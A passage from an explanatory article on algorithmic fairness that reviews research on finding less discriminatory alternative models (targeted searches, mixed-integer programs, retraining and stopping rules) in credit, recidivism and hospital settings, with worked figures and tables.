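The cost also rises with the difference in base rates. If p ranged from 0.15 to 0.95 in group A and from 0.05 to 0.85 in group B, the base rates would be 55% and 45%. The Bayes-optimal model's gap would then be 12.5 points, and closing it would cost 0.31 points of accuracy. Doubling the difference in base rates to 20 points, as in the original example, doubles the gap and quadruples the cost. In the most extreme case Zhao and Gordon consider, everyone in one group has the good outcome and nobody in the other does. Equal selection rates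 then force the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 100%, so with equal-sized groups the model is right at most half the time.

These conditions vary so much that the cost for a particular model has to be estimated. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes estimating it without training a model as large as the one in dispute. A plaintiff would train as few as seven small models with different penalties on the gap, fit a curve to the lowest loss achieved at each gap, and extrapolate the curve to the size of the firm's model. In the paper's formula, a larger model or more training data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. If the firm's model is well above the curve, a less discriminatory alternative should exist.

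The formula rests on strong assumptions, including that the other features are unrelated to group membership, though it also fitted simulated data that broke some of the theory's conditions. It measures the gap in average scores rather than the gap in selection rates, and these gaps can differ, as in the earlier example of two groups with equal base rates but very different selection rates.

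## What searches that target the gap have found

The calculations so far allow any list of decisions, but a firm needs a model that can score new applicants. In a targeted search, the firm looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups, rather than the lowest error as in ordinary training, and rejects any model whose error exceeds the baseline's by more than the tolerance. A few fair-lending practitioners in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describe building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within a 1–2% performance tolerance.

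Researchers who ran targeted searches usually found a model with a smaller gap. The amount of accuracy lost depended largely on how good the baseline was. Several also measured gaps in error rates, which are weaker evidence about selection rates.

### The first experiments

Much of this research goes back to studies from 2021. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in public policy problems, including education, housing safety and criminal justice. Islam, Pan and Foulds, in *Can We Obtain Fairness for Free?*, found that choosing sensible settings for fair learning methods could often improve fairness without reducing predictive performance.

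Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, built a search that needs only one fact about the existing model, its average loss, which measures how far predicted risks are from actual outcomes. The user sets a limit on loss, such as 1% more than the existing model's, and the search finds the smallest gap among models within that limit. The gap here is the difference between two groups' average predicted risks, which can differ from the selection-rate gap.

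The search on COMPAS used ProPublica's records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, half for the search and half for testing. The candidates were logistic regressions that used only age and number of prior offences, and their training loss was at most 1% above that of COMPAS.

| Model | Average predicted risk, black minus white defendants | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.194 | 0.102 |
| Candidate with the highest difference | 0.120 | 0.067 |
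| Candidate with the lowest difference | −0.060 | 0.095 |

Both candidates had a smaller gap and a lower loss than COMPAS. If a court chose between the two at random for each defendant, using the model with a difference of −0.060 twice as often as the one with a difference of 0.120, the average gap would be zero and the loss about 0.086. Removing the gap this way would give a lower loss than COMPAS but a higher loss than the more accurate candidate's 0.067.

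The search could not remove every disparity. Among defendants who reoffended, the smallest difference in average predicted risk was 0.049, compared with 0.156 for COMPAS. Among those who did not reoffend, it was 0.044, compared with 0.174. Black defendants had the higher average in both groups.

COMPAS was an easy baseline to beat. In another experiment, Coston and colleagues used a stronger one, the linear regression with the lowest loss. It predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 communities, and they measured the gap as the difference in average predictions between majority-white and majority-nonwhite communities.

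| Model | Gap on held-out data | Loss on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear regression | 0.339 | 0.0101 |
| Search with a 1% tolerance | 0.299 | 0.0103 |
| Search with a 5% tolerance | 0.286 | 0.0105 |
| Search with a 10% tolerance | 0.266 | 0.0108 |

Here a smaller gap came with a higher loss. A 1% tolerance narrowed the gap by 0.040. Raising the tolerance to 10% narrowed it by only another 0.033, for a total reduction of about a fifth. This fits the theory that each further reduction of the same size raises the loss by more. The losses have standard errors of 0.0007 to 0.0008, about as large as the differences between the losses, so the exact increase in loss is uncertain.

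### Applicants whose outcomes nobody saw

Unlike the crime data, a lender's data include outcomes only for the people it funded, but a fairer model has to score everyone who applies. Coston and colleagues studied this problem with 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. The bank funded 45% of them, and 2% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers compared applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions with everyone else.

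A common approach is to train and test only on funded loans. The researchers instead fit a model of default to the funded loans, use it to estimate the default risk of the other applicants, and then run the search on everyone. This works only if, among applicants with the same recorded features, those the bank funded were as likely to default as those it didn't. The assumption fails if, for example, loan officers noticed warning signs that the data don't include. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of getting a loan, or there would be no similar funded loans to learn from.

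The researchers simulated both funding decisions and defaults, using models fitted to the real data, so that they could compare the results with known outcomes. On held-out applicants, the searches that included estimated outcomes narrowed the gap in average predicted risk and ranked applicants about as well as the baselines. The search that used only funded loans narrowed the gap in its training data, but its gap on held-out applicants was larger than its baseline's. Testing only on funded applicants underestimated the gap for every model.

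The experiment is a good warning to lenders that test models only on their own borrowers, but it is weaker evidence that the remedy would work at a real bank. The simulated funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so the method's required assumption held by design.

### Searches that can rule out an alternative

A failed search normally proves little. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, address this with a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It works as follows:

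1. A linear model gives each feature a weight and approves applicant i if the weighted sum w·xᵢ is at least zero. The program has to choose the weights w.
2. For each past applicant, a variable lᵢ equals 1 if the model is wrong about that person and 0 if it is right.
3. Adding up these variables gives the number of good borrowers the model rejects and the number of defaulters it approves, in each group and overall.
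4. The program looks for the weights that give the smallest gap in error rates between groups. The overall *false negative rate*, which is the share of good borrowers the model rejects, can't be higher than the baseline's, and neither can the false positive rate.

The second step needs a constraint that connects the weights to the mistakes. If yᵢ is 1 for people who repaid and −1 for people who defaulted, it can take the form

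M·lᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ),

where γ is a very small positive number and M is a large one. If the model approves a defaulter or rejects a good borrower, the right-hand side is positive and lᵢ has to be 1. If the model is clearly right, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so lᵢ can be 0.

The limits on both error rates are stricter than a limit on accuracy. On the data used for the search, they rule out a model that is as accurate as the baseline but less profitable because it approves more defaulters.

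Software solves the program by dividing the possible models into branches and discarding any branch that can't contain a better model than the best found so far. It reports the smallest gap it has found and a lower limit on the gap that any linear model could achieve. When the two are equal, the firm has the least discriminatory linear model for those data. If no linear model can match the baseline's error rates, or the smallest possible gap is only slightly below the baseline's, the firm has evidence of no suitable alternative.

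The evidence covers only linear models with the same features and data. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore proposes comparing different types of model (a "horizontal" search) in addition to the usual search within one type (a "vertical" search). It uses mortgage lending as its example.

Gillis and colleagues count actual mistakes, while faster methods minimise a smooth substitute, such as the loss in the COMPAS experiment. A search that uses a substitute may miss a fairer model that performs as well, making it seem that a smaller gap would reduce performance. They also object that the method of Coston and colleagues can return a random mixture of models. A lender couldn't easily use such a mixture, because a rejected applicant could keep reapplying until the draw picked a model that approved them.

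*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) uses similar programs to find both the smallest and the largest gap among near-optimal models, in selection rates as well as in true positive rates. The models are scoring systems and decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees. Models less than 1% below the best training accuracy ranged from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable for a protected group, so a firm that looked only at training accuracy could end up almost anywhere in that range.

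One of their scoring systems, which predicts credit card default, shows one source of the gap. It adds 5 points for each of two late payments and 2 points for being female, and predicts default if the total is above 10. A man with both late payments and no other points scores 10, while a woman with the same record scores 12, so the model predicts default only for her. In the training data, the model predicts default for women 4.6 percentage points more often than for men.

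Langlade and colleagues also limited how many features a model could use. Stricter limits left a smaller range of gaps and could disproportionately harm particular groups. A firm that insists on a very simple model, perhaps to explain its decisions, may therefore exclude some fairer models. The under-1% figure is for training accuracy, so it describes how much choice a developer has during the search but doesn't measure how the chosen model will perform on new people.

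### Results on credit data

Gillis and colleagues tested their program on three public data sets: 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO, the 1,000 German loan records, and 32,561 census records for predicting income, which lenders sometimes use in credit scores. They compared men to women in the German and income data. In the FICO data, they compared people with short credit files to everyone else. A short file isn't a protected characteristic, but lenders use it as a proxy for one in internal audits.

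They used 60% of each data set to train a baseline, 20% to search for an alternative and 20% to test it. The baselines were logistic regressions and random forests, each in three situations: as trained, after the lender had tightened its standards, and after the share of people who repay had fallen. This gave 18 audits across the data sets. The search found a model with a smaller gap in every audit, and in 14 of them it proved that no linear model could do better on the search data.

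On the test data, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits. The table gives the results for the logistic regressions as trained.

| Held-out test data | Gap in false negative rates | Overall false negative rate | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German | 6.9 → 4.7 points | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income | 4.7 → 4.3 points | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

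The strongest result is on the FICO data, where the search removes more than three-quarters of the gap and each error rate rises by about one point. On the income data, performance improves slightly but the gap hardly changes.

In the German result, the alternative model was more accurate than the baseline but much less profitable for the lender. The percentages imply that the test set contained 139 good borrowers and 61 defaulters. The baseline approved 80 of the good borrowers and 21 of the defaulters, while the alternative approved 110 and 38. The alternative therefore made 67 mistakes, compared with the baseline's 80. Gillis and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default. By that rule, the baseline earned the equivalent of 17 good loans (80 − 3 × 21), and the alternative lost the equivalent of four (110 − 3 × 38).

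The alternative had met both limits on the data used for the search, but not on new people. Only two of the 18 audits, both with the income data, found an alternative whose error rates on the test data both stayed at or below the baseline's. Some of the excesses were small, as with FICO, and the searches against random forests allowed error rates slightly above the baseline's from the start. Still, the audits are better evidence that smaller gaps are available than that they can be achieved without raising error rates.

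Dai and colleagues calculated that the selection-rate gap in the German data could disappear with a loss of 0.4 points of accuracy if a model could change each person's decision separately. The linear search instead had to find one rule for everyone, using 56 features and only about 200 training records.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 real loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Of the borrowers, 15.2% defaulted within a year. The study compared groups by the ratio of their selection rates, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

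| Model | Selection-rate ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.734 |
| Neural network | 0.58 | 0.792 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.84 | 0.765 |

*Adversarial debiasing* trains a second model to guess each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the guesses are accurate. *Reweighing* gives some training records more influence than others. It raised the ratio of the two groups' approval rates to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. If the favoured group's approval rate stayed at 60%, raising the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 would raise the other group's rate from about 40% to 51%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 9.

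Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume, but the model with adversarial debiasing still had an AUC 2.7 points below the neural network's. A lender still using the logistic regression could improve both the ratio and the AUC by switching to the debiased model, while a lender already using the neural network would lose some ability to rank applicants.

### More than two groups at once

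Most of these experiments compare two groups, but the law protects several characteristics, and a search that narrows the gap between men and women might widen the one between younger and older applicants. A program can deal with this by minimising the largest gap between any two groups, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from six with four groups to 28 with eight.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo extend a program from Langlade and colleagues, which compares two groups, to handle more groups. The largest gap is always between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, so their program tracks only those two rates instead of comparing every pair of groups. The number of constraints therefore grows in proportion to the number of groups.

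They used this program in their study of Catalan prisons, with groups based on age, sex and nationality. They searched for models that would minimise the largest gap between groups in either false positive or false negative rates. The table gives the largest gaps on the held-out 2019 releases. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi, the model in use, with CatBoost, a method based on decision trees.

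| | Accuracy | Largest gap in false positive rates | Largest gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 11.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Scoring systems before the fairness search | 64.6% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Lowest-risk policy after the search | 71.2% | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |

Compared with RisCanvi, the lowest-risk policy has much smaller gaps and almost the same accuracy. But matching RisCanvi's accuracy is not hard, because only 29% of these people reoffended, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about 71% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which is more informative here, rose from 55.3% to 70.6%.

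Most of the reduction in the gaps also came before the fairness search. Singh and Castillo assembled a data set 17 times the size of RisCanvi's training data and trained their scoring systems on 10,135 of its releases. Before the search, these systems had gaps of 2.5 and 5.9 points on the 2019 releases. The search and the lowest-risk policy lowered the 2.5-point gap by 2 points and left the 5.9-point gap unchanged. They reduced the gaps more on the training releases, where the false positive gap fell from 30.1 points to 14.2 and the false negative gap from 15.7 to 8.9.

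The smallest gaps also depend partly on chance. Women accounted for 655 of the 17,542 releases in the full data set. If they made up the same share of the 1,881 people in the test, there were about 70 of them. Changing the prediction for one woman who didn't reoffend would then move women's false positive rate by about 2 points, so the data can't reliably measure a largest gap as small as 0.5 points.

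### A smaller gap from a better target

Better data explain most of the Catalan result, but in a hospital study the improvement came from predicting a different outcome. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, used data on 48,784 patients (5,582 Black and 43,202 White) to examine a commercial algorithm that automatically enrols the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a care programme. Because the programme is meant for the sickest patients, they measured accuracy for each group by how many chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had in the following year, and disparity by the difference between the two groups. Enrolled Black patients had more illnesses than enrolled White patients, so they had to be sicker to get in.

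Their main contribution is a statistical test of whether a better algorithm exists. They split the patients in half at random, train a candidate on one half and compare it with the existing algorithm on the other. The candidate must be more accurate for both Black and White patients, and also less unequal. They then resample the test half thousands of times to judge whether chance could explain the improvement.

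One lucky split could make a candidate that offers no real improvement look good, and someone bringing a discrimination claim has a reason to keep trying splits until they get one. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure on several splits and take the median p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real improvement. The median must be below 2.5% instead of the usual 5%. They prove that with enough splits, this rule is harder to manipulate than a single split. Seven splits would be enough if their results were independent.

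They used seven splits for the hospital, and the median p-value was 0.0001. The averages over those splits were as follows.

| Chronic illnesses per enrolled patient | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| White patients | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Difference | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The test supported the claim that disparity could be reduced by up to 64% without lowering accuracy for either group. It could confirm accuracy gains of only up to 9% without an increase in disparity.

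However, the candidates were ordinary models with no fairness requirement. The hospital's algorithm predicted health costs, while the candidates predicted illnesses, and the researchers measured accuracy by how well the models predicted illnesses. When they measured accuracy by costs instead, the test no longer gave convincing evidence of an improvement. The case therefore supports the argument about biased outcome measures more than the argument that many models are equally good at the same task. A hospital that wanted to identify its most expensive patients could say that the alternative serves a different purpose.

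The test may also give a negative result either because no better algorithm exists or because the search method that produces candidates is too weak to find one. Auerbach and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the test will detect an improvement if the search method is certain to find one eventually. They suggest that mixed-integer programs for linear models may meet this condition.

### From error rates to selection rates

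The studies differ so much in what they measured that their results can't be averaged.

| Study | Models and method | Measure of disparity | Change in disparity | Change in performance | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langlade and colleagues | Scoring systems and decision diagrams, mixed-integer program | Selection rates and true positive rates | Wide range, from favourable to unfavourable | Under 1% below the best accuracy | Training data |
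| Alcarva | Credit models, reweighing | Ratio of selection rates | From 0.67 or 0.58 to 0.85 | AUC down 1.1 points | 20,000 loan applications |
| Coston and colleagues | Logistic regressions, search within a loss limit | Average predicted risk | From 0.194 to between 0.120 and −0.060 | Loss lower than COMPAS | Held-out half of 7,214 defendants |
| Gillis and colleagues | Linear models, mixed-integer program | False negative rates | FICO: from 10.2 to 2.3 points | Both error rates up about 1 point | Held-out fifth of 10,459 records |
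| Singh and Castillo | Scoring systems, mixed-integer program and lowest-risk policy | False positive and false negative rates | From 7.5 to 0.5 and from 15.0 to 5.9 points | Accuracy down 0.3 points | 1,881 later releases |
| Auerbach and colleagues | Random forests that predict illness | Illnesses among enrolled patients | Up to 64% smaller | No loss | Held-out halves of 48,784 patients |

Only the first two studies in the table measured selection rates directly. Whether the error-rate results support the same conclusion depends on the base rates. A group's selection rate is

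base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), the difference between their selection rates is therefore

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

The bank in the first section has base rates of 70% and 55%. Overall, it approves 83% of the people who would repay and 25% of those who wouldn't. If a new model had these rates in both groups, accuracy would stay at 80% and the selection-rate gap would fall from 20 points to 15 × (0.83 − 0.25) = 8.7 points. For a firm like this one, a search that closed the gaps in both error rates would also remove much of the selection-rate gap, but not all of it. If the bank had started with the alternative model that approves 62% of each group, equalising the error rates would have created a gap of 8.7 points.

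The link is weaker if a search targets only one error rate, as the credit audits by Gillis and colleagues did. Suppose the bank gets better at recognising both good borrowers and likely defaulters in group B, so the approval rate rises from 77% to 83% for the good borrowers and falls from 17% to 10% for the likely defaulters. The true positive gap between the groups shrinks from 9 points to 3, but group B's selection rate stays at about 50% and the selection-rate gap at about 20 points. Creditworthy people in group B are better off, although comparing the groups' overall approval rates would show no improvement.

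## What retraining and choosing among models has found

A firm can train many models in the ordinary way, without regard to group or aiming for a smaller gap, and measure their gaps afterwards. It discards any model outside the tolerance and keeps the remaining model with the smallest gap.

How many sampled models must be discarded depends on the dataset. Dai and colleagues sampled logistic regressions at random and found that most were within even a very small tolerance on Adult and Health, while a substantial share fell outside a tolerance of two points on German Credit.

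### Why lenders choose after training

The 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in *The Fair Lending Model* show why this method appeals to lenders. Many firms fear that using race or sex to build a model counts as intentional discrimination, even when the aim is to narrow a gap. The researchers think this reading of the law is mistaken. Some firms therefore keep group data away from developers. A separate team tests the finished model, and one engineer recalled that developers were told only that they had to change it, without seeing the test results.

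Choosing among finished models keeps group data out of training. One engineer's firm trained as many alternatives as its budget allowed, with different features and settings, and used group data only to score the finished models. Its lawyers approved of this separation between group data and training. Most participants described a much narrower search, in which the firm removes one feature at a time and retrains.

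Some lenders are wary of even measuring a model's disparity repeatedly. One gives developers a tool that estimates disparity without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it. Its lawyer worried that a developer who ran the tool 150 times could infer the demographic information.

The legal test from Laufer and colleagues depends on projected results for future applicants. Retraining also suits this test, because a court can reasonably compare models of the same type on the same data.

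### Choosing among 100 models

Laufer and colleagues tested the method on Adult and German Credit, comparing men and women. They divided each data set into three parts, for training, choosing and testing. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model on random resamples of the training records, and for random forests they also varied the random seed. They imitated a firm's search by sampling up to 100 of these models and picking the one with the smallest gap on the second part. They compared the chosen model with the average of the sampled models on the third part, and repeated the search 2,000 times.

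The search paid no attention to performance, which they measured as utility, the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

| Adult | Change in gap | Change in utility | Chosen model had the smallest gap in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) | 73% of searches |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 points | −1.9 points | 64% |
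| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 points | +1.2 points | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +1.3 points | 30% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant. The decision tree had the largest, probably because a single tree can change a lot when its training records change, as Breiman had found. A random forest is more stable because it averages many trees. Random forests also had the highest utility of the three types, so a firm already using the best-performing type could expect to narrow its gap by only about a point. Utility rose too, so the firm would not have to give any up.

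On German Credit, the changes ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 0.2, and none was significant. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the small number of records and the tiny initial gap. The chosen model turned out to have the smallest gap in at most 1.8% of searches, hardly better than the 1% expected from picking one of 100 models at random.

The significance tests account for chance variation in which models a firm trains, but not in which people end up in the test data, because every search used the same split.

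The table's last column is also relevant to Scherer, King and Mrkonich's proposal that an employer should be liable only if it considered an alternative and rejected it. More than 60% of the time, a firm searching in good faith with random forests on Adult would reject a model that later proved to have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing firms for such rejections may be a bad idea.

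### A wide spread and a modest gain

In work revised in May 2026, Hays and colleagues trained about four million models to see how much the gap between White people and everyone else varies from model to model. They used the Adult data set, employment records from Alabama and mortgage applications from New York. From each source, they drew a sample of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models of each type on different parts of it. They repeated this with 45 samples and measured every model's gap and accuracy on the full data set.

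The gap often differed by about 20 points between the most and least discriminatory models, while accuracy nearly always differed by less than 5 points. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would therefore usually reduce accuracy only slightly. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where it could reduce accuracy by about 5 points.

However, a firm can't expect to narrow its gap by 20 points. The range runs from the worst model to the best, and a typical model is in the middle. The extremes are also very rare, and the range includes models from all 45 samples, whereas a firm has only one sample. The standard deviation is a better guide to what a firm can gain. The table gives the average gap in points, its standard deviation after the ± sign, and the average accuracy.

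| | Adult | Employment | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 ± 1.0, 82.4% | 7.3 ± 1.5, 78.0% | 30.0 ± 2.1, 73.4% |
| Random forest | 6.0 ± 1.3, 81.8% | 3.2 ± 1.4, 81.0% | 19.2 ± 5.2, 74.8% |
| Boosted trees | 10.9 ± 1.3, 82.1% | 6.3 ± 1.3, 80.8% | 19.4 ± 1.3, 78.0% |

If gaps follow a bell curve, the smallest gap among 60 models is on average about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. For boosted trees on Adult, choosing that model would reduce the gap from 10.9 points to about 7.9. This reduction of about 3 points is useful but far smaller than 20 points. A firm that compares models on a small data sample would get a smaller reduction, since part of a model's apparent advantage is luck.

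The benefit of training more models shrinks quickly. On the same assumption, the best of 10 boosted-tree models would have a gap 2.0 points below the average, the best of 60 would be 3.0 points below, and the best of 1,000 would be 4.2 points below. Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a point on average. In several settings, the gains were already extremely small after fewer than 10 models. A lender that limits its developers to a few dozen checks for disparity may therefore be giving up very little.

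Changing the type of model could matter more than retraining. On the mortgage data, switching from logistic regression to boosted trees cut the average gap by 10.6 points and raised accuracy by 4.6 points. A logistic regression with a gap that small would be five standard deviations below the average for logistic regressions. On Adult, switching from boosted trees to a random forest cut the gap by 4.9 points and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) similarly reports that a small set of models could measure disagreement between models almost as well as a set of roughly two million, provided the small set varied both the training data and the models' settings.

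Hays and colleagues also combined retraining with Fairlearn, a software package that limits the gap during training, and set the limit at 20 points. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, the average gap fell from 30.0 to 24.1 points and its standard deviation rose from 2.1 to 5.8, while accuracy hardly changed. Because the gap varied much more between models, retraining would be more likely to produce one with a gap well below the average. But Fairlearn uses group membership in training, which many lenders want to avoid.

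### Whether large lenders would see the same spread

Lenders often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, with richer credit histories than public data contain. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger samples to vary less, and say their results may not match those of real lenders.

For a logistic regression with a fixed set of features, the variation from the choice of training records shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records. With 300,000 records instead of 3,000, a standard deviation of 1.0 points would fall to about 0.1. The best of 60 models would then be about 0.2 points better than the average model, which is too little to matter in most disputes.

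Large neural networks may behave differently, because their results also depend on the random seed. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes earlier work on language models in which changing only the seed produced very different fairness results. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six versions of a speech recognition model that differed only in their seeds varied in how unequally they served ethnic groups. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, results varied 2.7 times as much between versions as the margin of error from a single version would suggest. These studies concern language and speech, not decisions to select people, so they don't show how much a lender's gap would vary.

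### A rule for when to stop

The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues, which tells a firm when one more model is no longer worth its cost, works as follows:

1. The firm fixes its training procedure. It also decides what one more model costs, c, and what narrowing the gap by one point is worth, b. The smallest expected improvement worth paying for is γ = c/b.
2. It trains a model, measures the gap and notes the smallest gap so far, u.
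3. It calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a gap below u. After t models, where t is at least 2, the limit is p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)), where δ is the risk of error the firm accepts, such as 5%.
4. It multiplies p by an upper limit on how much smaller the next gap could be. Without further assumptions this is u, because a gap can't shrink by more than its full size.
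5. If the product is below γ, the firm stops and uses the best model so far. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

The limit in step 3 holds for every t at once, with probability 1 − δ, so the firm can check after each model and stop whenever the result allows. Ordinary statistical limits are valid only if the firm sets the number of models in advance.

Suppose one more model costs a bank $50 and each point of gap removed is worth $100 to it, so γ is half a point. Suppose also that the smallest gap found so far stays at 8 points. After 60 models, p is 11.3%, and p times the gap is 0.9 points. This is more than γ, so the bank has to continue. It can stop after 122 models.

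By then the bank has spent $6,100, although removing the remaining 8 points would be worth only $800. The rule is this cautious because it allows for any better model having no gap at all, and because it uses a high upper limit on the chance of finding a better model. After 60 models, the true chance that the next will be the best yet is about 1.6% on average. If the bank can justify assuming that models become rarer as their gaps get smaller, it can halve the limit in step 4 and stop after 54 models. In the experiments, following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than necessary, and the rule did worse for logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

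The model with the smallest measured gap usually has a somewhat larger true gap, because its measured gap is partly luck. The guarantee also assumes that this difference does not shrink as the search finds models with smaller measured gaps. That assumption often failed in the experiments. On the employment data, the true expected improvement exceeded the limit at some point in 16% to 38% of searches, depending on the type of model, when the target was 5%. This never happened on the mortgage data with ordinary training. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their artificial set-up, which drew models repeatedly from a fixed pool, and expect the assumption to hold in practice. A court might want evidence of that before relying on the certificate.

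Because the certificate covers only the procedure the firm fixed in advance, it doesn't show that the gap is small or hard to avoid. On the mortgage data, a lender could obtain a certificate for its logistic regression, which has a gap of nearly 30 points, even though boosted trees are more accurate and have a gap of about 19. To cover both, the lender could fix a procedure that picks the model type at random for each run. But the lender couldn't use early results to guide later runs, as a good developer normally would, because the proof requires every run to follow the same procedure independently.

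A regulator can also run the calculation in reverse, using the models a firm trained and the point at which it stopped to estimate how little the firm must value a smaller gap for stopping to make sense. If that value looks unreasonably low, the regulator has a specific reason to call the search inadequate.

### When there are fewer places than qualified people

Retraining reaches only some of the possible near-optimal models, so Apicella and colleagues call a set of retrained networks an "empirical" Rashomon set to distinguish it from the full one. The full set is far larger. For 1,000 people in German Credit and a two-point tolerance, the formula from Dai and colleagues gives roughly 10^120 lists of decisions, although drawing from them at random does little to help find a fair one.

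Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, study what retraining misses when an organisation has a fixed number of places, such as job openings or beds. They measure the value of a selection by how many of the chosen people are qualified. If n′ of n people are qualified and k′ of the k people chosen are qualified, the number of equally valuable selections is

C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′),

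where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. If six of ten applicants are qualified, and an employer fills five places with four qualified people and one unqualified person, there are 15 × 4 = 60 such selections. With 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and 25 places of which 21 go to qualified people, there are about 2 × 10^19.

Jain and colleagues' case study is a hospital that enrols patients in a care programme. They used a partly synthetic version of real hospital records and counted a patient as qualified if the patient would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. In each of 250 simulations, the hospital enrolled the patients with the highest predicted chance of qualifying from a group of 1,000. The researchers produced hundreds of near-optimal models by varying the features, resampling the training data, shuffling the order of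 the records or adjusting the finished networks' internal weights.

The measure of discrimination is the average number of illnesses among enrolled Black patients divided by the average among enrolled White patients. A ratio above 1 means Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled. The table compares the lowest ratio each method found with the ratio in an equally valuable selection that favours the sickest patients.

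| Places, as a share of patients | Qualified patients | Lowest ratio from the four methods | Selection that favours the sickest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 1.12 to 1.19 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 55% | 1.10 to 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 32% | 1.25 to 1.31 | 1.21 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.24 to 1.30 | 0.90 |

No method found a selection with a ratio of 1 or less, although such selections existed in three of the four situations. When 32% of patients qualified but there were places for only 25%, between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients were not enrolled under any model, depending on the method. Many models also led to the same selection. Shuffling the training records produced 959 near-optimal models but only 75 different selections, while resampling the data produced 997 models, each with a different selection. An organisation that only shuffles its records may therefore greatly overestimate how widely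 it has searched.

Jain and colleagues give several reasons why retraining fails to find fairer selections. No method can sample all near-optimal models, and a model's loss on past data is an imperfect guide to how many qualified people it will select. Organisations also nearly always take the people with the highest scores, so a small change in scores seldom changes who is selected. All the models can also share the same bias, because they are trained on the same features and records. For example, every near-optimal model made systematically lower predictions for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, and no amount of retraining on those data would remove that difference.

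The comparison makes retraining look worse than it is. The researchers built the selection that favours the sickest using the following year's illnesses, which a hospital can't know when it enrols patients. So no model could have found some of the missing selections with the available features. The ratio also measures how sick the enrolled patients were, not how often the hospital enrolled each group, so these results don't give a selection-rate gap.

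Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery as one remedy. With 200 places, the hospital would give 150 to the patients with the highest scores and draw the other 50 from the next 100 patients, with better odds for higher scores. In the simulations where 32% of patients were qualified and there were places for 25%, the share of enrolled patients who were qualified fell only from about 87.5% to 86.9%. The lottery spread places among more people than the retrained models did, but its lowest ratio was 1.11, almost the same as the best result from retraining, because entry to the draw still depended on a single model's scores. Better features, or more records from the patients whom the models underrate, would address that problem more directly.

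## Whether the smaller gap holds for new people

A firm that measures many models on the same people and keeps the one with the smallest gap will usually underestimate that model's true gap. Each measured gap is the true gap plus an error that depends on who happens to be in the data. The error probably made the chosen model's gap look smaller than it is, and that won't carry over to new applicants. Keeping the data out of training doesn't prevent this, because the firm still used the data to choose the model.

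### How much of an improvement can be luck

Suppose a firm tests two models on 500 people from each of two groups. The models have the same true selection rates, and so the same true gap, but they disagree about 10% of people. In each group, about 50 people therefore get a different decision from the second model. Each disagreement moves the second model's measured selection rate up or down by one 500th, and chance determines how far these changes cancel out. The difference between the two measured gaps has a standard error of

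√(0.10/500 + 0.10/500) = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points, with one term for each group.

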